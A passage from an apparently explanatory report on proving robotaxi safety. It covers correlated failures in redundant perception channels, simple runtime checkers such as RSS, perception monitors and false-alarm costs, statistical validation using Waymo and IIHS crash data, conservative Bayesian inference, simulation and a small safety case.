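or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The second channel has reduced misses by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, and a third channel that fails in the same rain would hardly help.

The example taxi can persistently miss at most one pedestrian in 3.3 million. Two independent channels would meet this limit if each missed no more than one in about 1,800. If 10% of each channel's misses had a cause that also made the other channel fail, each could miss at most one in 333,000.

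Independence also determines how much testing a developer can avoid. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, set a target of one death per billion hours of driving. They estimate that demonstrating this directly would take about a billion hours of driving. They propose to validate sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded data, partly by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. Two independent subsystems that each fail dangerously once in 32,000 hours would reach the target. If 10% of each subsystem's dangerous failures shared a cause with the other's, each could fail only once in 100 million hours, and the recorded data would be far too little to show it.

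### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers had tried diversity long before cars used neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the computer uses the majority result. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. (Nancy Leveson later developed the STPA method described earlier.)

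Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas we would expect only about 126 such inputs from their individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. On two of those 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

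Some of the students had made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student covered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which engineers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. They did not reject N-version programming, but concluded that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

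In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 predicted if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs still removed about two thirds of the failures, reducing the average from 387 inputs for a single program to 131, but independent failures would have brought it below one.

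Developers can measure shared failures when they are this common, but not when they are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the rates life-critical systems need, because developers would have to observe joint failures, which almost never happen at those rates.

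### How often networks and sensors fail together

Neural networks that do the same task also tend to make errors on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks with different data, designs and starting weights to classify simple images, such as handwritten characters. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If two channels each miss a share p of pedestrians and their misses have correlation r, they both miss a share

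p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.60, both networks would miss in about one in 1,700 cases, so the second network would prevent only 40% of the misses. Street scenes may give a different correlation from handwritten characters. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about pictures shared so many errors that together they were worth fewer than three independent voters.

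In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared seven networks on images from a driving simulator. They calculated how often both networks in a pair were wrong about the same object, counting false detections as well as misses. Two networks from the YOLO family were both wrong in 15.6% of cases, while FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong in 7.1%. Nagao and Machida conclude that networks with different designs compensate better for each other's errors, but this is only a tendency. The worst of their 21 pairs, at 15.8%, combined SSD with one of the YOLO networks, so a developer has to measure each pair.

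Separate sensors should do better, since darkness affects a camera but not a lidar. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera network and one lidar network on the same recorded street scenes and noted which objects each detected. The last column below is the product of the two networks' miss rates.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
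|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Traffic cones | 53.0% | 55.5% | 38.7% | 29.4% |
| All objects within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |

These rates are much higher than a robotaxi's would be, because Cao and colleagues used published research networks on single frames, counted distant and partly hidden objects, and treated a detection in the wrong place as a miss. The overlap is more informative than the rates. Within 10 metres, the misses have a correlation of about 0.16. If two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 had the same correlation, they would both miss about one in 6,200, or 160 times as many as independent channels. Nobody knows whether the correlation stays the same when misses are that rare.

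### Relying on cameras alone

Some developers want cars to drive with cameras and no lidar or radar, usually arguing that people drive by eye. Extra sensors also add cost, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that expensive technology will not spread to millions of cars. More sensors complicate the car too, because the software has to decide what to do when their readings conflict.

The main technical objection to relying on cameras alone is that a camera doesn't measure distance directly. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) reports that the best camera-only method ranked 75th of 338 on a public leaderboard for detecting objects in street scenes, and that the first 67 methods all used lidar. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a camera-only detector missed several objects because it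 lacked depth cues. In the same paper, a lidar-only detector missed almost everything when 90% of its measurements were deleted, and adding a clean camera recovered some of the objects. The evidence therefore favours combining sensors rather than replacing cameras with lidar.

A leaderboard measures average accuracy, which can hide persistent misses. A company with far more data might do much better than these research networks. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because it assumes that the software understands a scene as well as a driver does.

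The safety of a driverless taxi depends heavily on what else would detect a pedestrian whom the cameras miss. More cameras help if one has mud on its lens, but darkness affects them all. A developer who relies on cameras alone would have to show that they persistently miss no more than one pedestrian in 3.3 million. If the developer adds an equally good lidar channel, and 10% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes the other miss too, the limit for each channel relaxes to one in 333,000. That is a substantial advantage, but much smaller than if the two channels failed independently.

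### A simple checker for a complex planner

Because nobody can verify a learned planner weight by weight, engineers can have a much simpler program check its decisions while it drives. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes a well-known version called Simplex. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler controller that engineers can verify when the system approaches an unsafe state.

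Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, provides rules that such a checker can apply. RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in a crash, since another car can always run into it. The aim is that the car never causes one. One of its rules sets a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead,

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B,

where v is the taxi's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The taxi takes t seconds to respond, during which it might still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected from the vehicle ahead. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

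Suppose both vehicles travel at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 5.6 + 0.2 + 11.7 − 7.7 = 9.8 metres.

If the planner proposes to close the gap to 7 metres, the checker rejects the trajectory and the taxi brakes. An engineer can verify the checker's rule with a calculator and test the code that applies it at every combination of speeds, which is impossible for a learned planner.

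The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the taxi can count on only 4 m/s² in the wet and the vehicle ahead might brake at 10 m/s², the minimum rises to 17.2 metres. In city traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the taxi would keep falling back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to avoid such overly defensive driving, and leave the braking values to discussions with regulators. Even the longer gap isn't enough if the vehicle ahead hits a parked lorry and stops dead.

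The checker's main weakness is that it relies on perception for distances and speeds. If perception estimates that the vehicle ahead is 12 metres away when it is 8, the checker approves a gap that is too short. If perception misses a pedestrian, the checker has no distance to check and lets the taxi accelerate towards her. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensing to prevent such errors, so the whole car's safety again depends on how independently the sensors fail.

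Aniculaesei and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving their checker its own access to the lidar. The checker uses the vehicle's speed and steering angle to calculate a zone around it based on the braking path. It can trigger an emergency stop if the lidar detects an obstacle there, without needing to recognise the obstacle as a person. A second check rejects camera images that are too blurred.

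This design covers only stationary obstacles, and a pedestrian may enter the zone too late for the taxi to stop. If she steps out 8 metres ahead of the example taxi when it is travelling at 40 km/h, the checker detects her at once, but the taxi still hits her at about 35 km/h. To prevent the collision, the planner would have needed to predict her movement while she was on the pavement, a complicated task that the checker was meant to avoid.

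### Detecting unreliable perception

Other monitors look for signs that perception has become unreliable, such as unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that records which of a network's neurons switch on for each training image. On the road, it rejects the network's output if the current pattern is not in the record. Even 40 neurons can form about a trillion patterns, so an ordinary street may not produce an exact match.

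An unfamiliar image, such as the earlier example of a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, doesn't always cause an error, and the network may miss someone in an image that looks ordinary.

Engineers can also compare channels. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a monitor that compares the lidar, camera, radar and combined outputs in pairs to work out which one has failed. Comparison catches disagreements, but not objects that every channel misses. In Cao and colleagues' data for objects within 10 metres, 23.9% of objects were missed by exactly one of the two networks and 5.2% by both. Comparing the networks would therefore have exposed 82% of the objects that at least one of them missed.

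Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, instead predict whether an error will make the system unsafe. A car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps its distance needs no alarm. In one simulation, an aircraft must stay within 5 metres of a runway's centreline. The monitor forecasts the aircraft's next few deviations from its past deviations, the network's recent outputs and the conditions, and acts on the pessimistic end of the forecast. The researchers found the method effective for both the aircraft and a lane-keeping car. However, satellite navigation can provide the aircraft's true position, while a self-driving taxi has no comparable independent measurement of its distance from a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

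### What false alarms cost

The safety cage of SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, rejected about 93% of the network's false detections within 80 metres, but also 1.8% of its correct ones. At ten images a second, this means the cage wrongly rejects a correct detection about once every six seconds while a pedestrian is in view.

SMIRK discards a detection when its monitor raises an alarm. A driverless taxi should instead drive more cautiously, so that a false alarm delays the taxi but does not hide a pedestrian. Developers can then make the monitor more or less sensitive. The figures below are invented, for a fleet of 4,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day and would together have four dangerous misses a day without a monitor.

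| Setting | Dangerous misses caught | Caught per day | False alarms per taxi | False alarms in the fleet per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 50% | 2 | One in 1,000 hours | 40 |
| Medium | 90% | 3.6 | One in 10 hours | 4,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 3.96 | One an hour | 40,000 |

If every false alarm stops a taxi for two minutes, false alarms at the strict setting take up about 3% of the fleet's driving time. Compared with the medium setting, the strict setting catches one more dangerous miss about every three days but causes 36,000 extra stops a day.

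Those stops also carry risk. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that unnecessary braking does not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but some drivers don't. If one sudden stop in 100,000 injures someone, the extra stops cause 0.36 injuries a day. The extra catches prevent at most 0.18 collisions a day if half of the pedestrians would have jumped clear anyway. Beyond some point, a more sensitive monitor therefore makes the fleet less safe as well as less available.

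A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. If the taxi slows from 40 to 30 km/h instead of stopping, a false alarm delays its passengers by only a few seconds, and the taxi can still halt within 10 metres instead of 16. Developers can also require an alarm to last for several frames before the taxi responds, but at 40 km/h the taxi travels 5.6 metres during a half-second wait.

Alarms also cluster, which the daily averages don't show. The monitors in all of a city's taxis may flag the first heavy rain after a dry summer as unfamiliar at the same time. If every taxi responds by stopping or asking for help, the monitor becomes a common cause of failure, much as the requests for confirmation did in the San Francisco power cut.

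## Measuring whether the car meets the target

Counting deaths and dividing by the miles the fleet drives is a slow way to find out whether the example taxi meets its target of one death in 250 million miles. Deaths are so rare that thousands of taxis can drive for a year without producing enough data to tell. The same method works well for dented bumpers, which happen often.

### The rule of three

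Suppose the taxi causes deaths at a steady rate of λ per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn). If a given rate would make that probability less than 5%, a death-free record is good evidence against that rate. The highest rate that the record leaves open satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 million miles without a death, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3 per 100 million miles, which is still nearly three times the human rate. (A method with 95% confidence gives a wrong bound at most one time in 20.)

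In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used an equivalent formula with the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 (which rounds to 3) by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The example taxi has a stricter target, so it needs 3 × 250 million, or 750 million miles, which its fleet of 4,000 would take about three and a half years to drive.

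A good taxi can easily fail this test. One that exactly meets the target has a 95% chance of at least one death in 750 million miles, and one that is ten times as safe still has a 26% chance. After one death, reaching the same conclusion takes about 1.2 billion miles in total.

### Proving a margin over human drivers

The rule of three gives the smallest possible distance, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers by a fraction A. If H is the human death rate, the distance is about

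n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H).

The factor 6.2 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the trial succeeds if the car really is that much better. For a 20% improvement the formula gives 11 billion miles, and for a 5% improvement it gives 215 billion. Small improvements take so many miles to prove because of the A² term. If developers accept a 50% chance that the trial fails even though the car is 20% better, 5 billion miles are enough.

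More frequent events need far less driving, as the RAND figures show.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any event to show at most that rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

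The formula is unreliable for very safe cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based such estimates on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a 90% improvement, the formula gives 70 million miles. But human drivers would average only 0.76 deaths over that distance, and nearly half the time they would have none, so even 70 million miles without a death would be weak evidence that the car is safer.

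Kalra and Paddock also warned that the death rate for human drivers changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. If a fleet takes ten years to match today's drivers, human drivers may have become safer by then.

Software engineers had met the same problem in aircraft. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. At one failure in a billion hours, a common requirement in aviation, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for a single computer. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They considered an assessor who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so it has only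 an even chance of running for another t hours.

The taxi's target is less extreme. At 15 mph (24 km/h), its 750 million miles would take 50 million hours, which a large fleet can drive. In 2016, Google's self-driving fleet had driven a total of about 1.3 million test miles. Waymo, its successor, now covers that distance in less than three days. But it drives these miles with paying passengers on public streets, so most of the evidence is collected after the decision to open the service.

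### Waymo's serious-injury figures

Waymo publishes the largest record of any driverless fleet. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 94.8% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark predicts, a difference of 55 crashes. If the benchmark predicts E crashes and Waymo had x, then

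E − x = 55 and x = 0.052 × E,

which gives E ≈ 58 and x ≈ 3. The published city rates imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

With three observed crashes, the usual 95% interval for the underlying number is 0.62 to 8.8. Dividing by the human figure of 58 gives 1% to 15%, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes, using counts that come from Waymo or are calculated from its percentages.

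| Crashes with | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 79% to 85% |
| An injury, after hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 84% to 97% |
| An injury, after a collision with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 74% to 94% |
| An injury, when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 36% to 58% |

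On these figures, Waymo has not made its passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, which often happen because the other driver fails to stop.

As of 25 November 2026, Waymo had not added any data from after June. In March, Waymo (2026) had reported a 92% reduction over 170 million miles. At the same benchmark rate, that is also about three crashes, so Waymo seems to have counted no new ones in the next 100 million miles. Even if the cars were still crashing at the earlier rate, there would be about a one-in-six chance of no crashes over that distance, so the rise from 92% to 95% doesn't show that the cars improved.

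The count of serious injuries may also be delayed. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and classes the crash as "unknown" until it has the report. If three of these unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%, which is still large.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's cars have been in at least three fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a passenger in another vehicle. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after a hit-and-run driver struck him (*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, 2026). In August 2026, another vehicle struck a pedestrian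 in Dallas and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo car (Alvarez, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, 2026). Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths, so there may have been others.

Two of these crashes fall within the 271 million miles, and by Waymo's definition both should be among its three serious crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four of the same five areas, excluding freeways. At that rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

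The interval for two observed crashes runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's record is compatible with anything from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more. If its cars were exactly as dangerous as human-driven ones, they would have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, and Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

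The example taxi's target would be even harder to confirm. With two deaths in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly six times the target of 0.40.

Nobody has blamed Waymo for the San Francisco or Dallas crash, and the motorcyclist ran into a Waymo car from behind. Counting no deaths against the company would be fair only if the human figure also left out drivers who were in a fatal crash through no fault of their own.

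### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and counts each vehicle in a crash separately. Counting vehicles avoids the mismatch between fleet and national figures described earlier. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crash rate with the lower figure would make the robotaxi look much worse than it was.

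Reporting rules can distort the comparison even more. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months from federal records. At 4 million miles a week, that is nearly 8 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 3.3. But Waymo had to report scrapes that few drivers would report to the police, and in 41% of its reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

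NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for this. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes, so the correction can't explain its 95% reduction in those.

Adjusting the benchmark for location has a larger effect than correcting it for unreported crashes. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. In San Francisco this gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the whole urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and geography probably explains most of the rest. If the benchmark is instead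 1.27 corrected only for unreported crashes, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco becomes 64%. The location adjustment is reasonable, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with downtown drivers, but the size of the reduction depends on it.

Waymo can't adjust for time of day with the available mileage data, although crashes are more frequent at night. The comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in 2026. Even on surface streets, an injury count would include such an incident only if someone got hurt. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, objects that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

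Infobae also reports a version of the earlier risk-subsidy objection, that the figures mostly show the effect of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly answer this objection. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was 90% against human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars account for little of the difference. Waymo's involvement is again a limitation, and the comparison still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

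Waymo's own researchers developed the method, and the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published their peer-reviewed analyses of 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Later updates apply the same method to data that no reviewer has examined. Outsiders can download the case numbers and repeat the calculation, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

### An independent check

IIHS, which American insurers fund, made a separate comparison covering 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash reports from all operators. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property or during manual driving, and events that weren't crashes, leaving 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which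 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where the cars drove few miles. The study included only three crashes with cyclists. That rate was 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the study can't show whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers around cyclists. Even the low end of that interval, a 62% reduction, is well short of the 86% reduction that Waymo reports. However, Waymo's figure counts only injury crashes, covers more miles and uses a higher benchmark.

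The main weakness is that three people judged the incidents from brief, often redacted accounts written by the companies. But their errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Waymo would have needed 203 crashes instead of 64 to match the human rate. For that to be the true count, the three would have to have wrongly dismissed 139, or 45%, of the 308 incidents in this group that they judged too minor. Mentions of police involvement support their judgement, appearing in 68% of the cases they marked "yes" and 16% of those they marked "no".

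Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody on board, and their crashes injured people less often. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, because Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and airbags in the struck car deploy whether or not the taxi is empty. However, a taxi that drives two miles for each mile it carries a passenger exposes other people to twice the traffic, and a rate per vehicle mile doesn't count that added exposure.

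### What other operators publish

Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes serious enough for the IIHS study, but outsiders can't calculate its crash rate without knowing how far its cars drove. Tesla publishes miles between crashes for its driver-assistance system, but a person supervises the system, so the figures measure the car and driver together and can't be used as a driverless record.

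Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month for each location, separately for supervised and driverless operation. They also want each crash to have a single record, with injuries rated on the scale that police use. Reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

### Which miles count after a software update

Waymo's figures combine all its driverless miles across software versions. The company says that dividing them by version would leave too few miles in each group for a statistical comparison, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Both points are true, but the total is still an average that includes past versions, so it does not separately measure the version passengers ride with now.

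That average could make a bad update hard to notice. Suppose a new version drove 20 million miles and had serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers. It would add about four crashes to the three already counted, and Waymo's overall reduction would fall only from 95% to about 88%. That figure would still be excellent, even though the cars then on the road would be no better than human drivers.

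If only the miles since the last update count, there is much less evidence to work with. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and changes its software once a month collects about 17 million miles per version. Human drivers would have 3.7 serious crashes over that distance, so a month without any is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the version is better than human. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles without one, or eight months of driving.

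Developers can keep some of the older evidence by running both versions of the software on the same recorded situations. If the versions behave identically in 99% of them, the old record is still good evidence about those situations. But the remaining 1% may include the most dangerous ones, since engineers usually change software to correct its behaviour in difficult situations.

### Combining prior confidence with new miles

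Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* that assessors also need some reason for confidence beforehand, since driving alone provides too little evidence before a large deployment. That reason might come from design reviews, tests of components or an earlier version's record. Bayesian statistics combines such prior confidence with new data, but normally requires the assessor to state a probability for every possible death rate, which nobody can do honestly. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities compatible with them.

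Suppose the taxi's developers aimed well beyond the target of p = one death in 250 million miles. On the strength of their engineering evidence, they are 90% confident that the true rate is at most g = one in 2.5 billion. The most pessimistic reading puts all of that 90% exactly at g, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, because a car that only barely misses the target is the hardest to expose by driving. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the taxi meets the target is

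0.9e^(−gn) / (0.9e^(−gn) + 0.1e^(−pn)).

The table shows the result for three levels of prior confidence. The fleet drives 219 million miles a year.

| Prior confidence in one death per 2.5 billion miles | Confidence in the target after a death-free year | Death-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 818 million |
| 70% | 84% | 582 million |
| 90% | 95% | 208 million |

The taxi needs to drive little more than a quarter of the 750 million miles required by the rule of three if the prior evidence is strong. It needs more if that evidence is weak, because the method uses the worst case wherever the assessor has stated no belief.

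The developers have to aim for a death rate below the target for this to work. If they were 90% confident only that the taxi met the target, then in the most pessimistic case there would be a 90% chance that its death rate was exactly the target and a 10% chance that it was just above. Death-free miles can't distinguish two nearly equal rates, so the developers' confidence would stay at 90% however far the fleet drove.

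If a death occurs, the assessor must also state a lowest believable rate. Without one, the pessimistic reading could put the 90% on a rate of zero, which the death would disprove. If the lowest rate is one death in 25 billion miles, a single death within the first 208 million miles reduces the confidence from 95% to about 17%. The result depends heavily on this lowest rate, which is also a guess.

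Developers can also use the method to reuse evidence after a software update. If they are 95% confident in the old version and 98% confident that the update made nothing worse, they can be at least 93% confident in the new version before it drives a mile. But the method doesn't protect them against overconfidence. If the evidence justified only 50% confidence instead of 90%, the 208 million miles would raise the justified confidence to 68%, while they would report 95%.

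Popov and colleagues' model is one way to support the prior figure with a calculation. It divides driving into eight states, depending on whether the car is at a junction, whether it is going faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether a hazard requires it to brake. In the hazardous states, the car may detect the danger in time, late or never. A computer simulates long drives to find how often they end in an accident. The rates at which the car moves between states come from recordings of human drivers, so the calculation assumes that an automated car would meet hazards as often as those drivers did.

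Dong and colleagues assess a single network by combining how often each kind of input occurs in use with how easily small changes to that input cause a wrong answer. For example, if 99% of images have an error rate of 0.01% and the other 1% have an error rate of 2%, the overall rate is about 0.03%, and two thirds of it comes from the rare images. An assessor who tested only common images would estimate 0.01%, about a third of the overall rate.

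### What simulation adds, and when to believe it

Simulation lets developers concentrate on dangerous moments instead of waiting for them. If fᵢ is how often the taxi meets situation i per mile, and pᵢ is the probability that it kills someone there, the death rate is Σ fᵢ × pᵢ. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, close in front of the taxi, once in 10,000 miles. A hundred thousand simulated encounters then correspond to a billion miles of driving. If 20 of them end in a collision and one collision in ten is fatal, this situation contributes

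0.0001 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile,

or half of the taxi's budget. The developers still need real driving to estimate fᵢ. If people step out twice as often as they assumed, this one situation uses up the whole budget.

The simulator must also be accurate in the cases that matter most. Suppose the real taxi stops from 40 km/h in 16 metres on a test track, while the simulated one stops in 15.4. With this 4% error, if the pedestrian is 15.7 metres away, the simulated taxi stops in time but the real one hits her at about 7 km/h. Developers therefore compare the simulator with track tests on wet and dry roads, and keep some of those tests out of the data they use to tune it.

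Testing artificial sensor data requires checking whether the perception network misses the same objects as it does in real data, as well as comparing average error rates. Engineers could rebuild 10,000 recorded pedestrians in the simulator and run the network on both sets. Suppose it misses 100 pedestrians in each set, but only 20 of them are the same people. The error rates are equal, but the simulator has failed to reproduce what makes a pedestrian hard to detect, so its results on new situations deserve little trust.

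Engineers can also compare the simulator's forecasts with the collisions that happen on the road. If it predicts 40 minor collisions over the next 10 million miles and the fleet has 70, it is too optimistic, since chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Accurate predictions of minor collisions make its predictions of fatal ones more credible, but engineers can't check those directly until enough fatal collisions have occurred.

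Some scenario tests start from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal mistakes that people make. But the test included only crashes that human drivers had been in, so it could not reveal mistakes that only the software would make, such as pulling over with a person under the car.

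## Arguing and judging the safety case

A regulator has to decide whether the example taxi may carry passengers before the fleet has driven most of the miles that will make up its crash record. The developers therefore have to explain why the evidence they already have is enough. They set out that explanation in a safety case so that someone else can check it. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

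### A small safety case for the taxi

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is a record that bears on it, such as a set of test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. Context specifies what the claim is about, and an assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proof. Many engineers draw these parts as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

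The case below covers pedestrians whom the taxi fails to recognise. The limits come from the earlier calculations, and the test results are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Unrecognised pedestrians account for at most 3 deaths per 100 million hours |
| Context | The taxi's written operational design domain and one named software version |
| Assumptions | Two pedestrians cross ahead each hour, half of those the taxi misses jump clear, and one in ten of the rest dies |
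| Claim 1 | The taxi persistently misses at most one pedestrian in 3.3 million |
| Claim 1a | The camera and lidar channels each miss at most one in 333,000 |
| Claim 1b | At most 10% of each channel's misses also affect the other channel |
| Evidence for 1a and 1b | In 6 million recorded encounters, each channel missed 10 pedestrians, and at least one channel detected every pedestrian |
| Claim 2 | Once either channel reports a pedestrian, the taxi brakes as designed |
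| Evidence for 2 | Track tests on wet and dry roads |

Claims 1a and 1b support claim 1 because 10% of one in 333,000 is one in 3.3 million, and claim 1 supports the main claim through the multiplication used earlier. The evidence for claim 1a is good because ten misses in 6 million encounters give a 95% upper limit of about one in 350,000.
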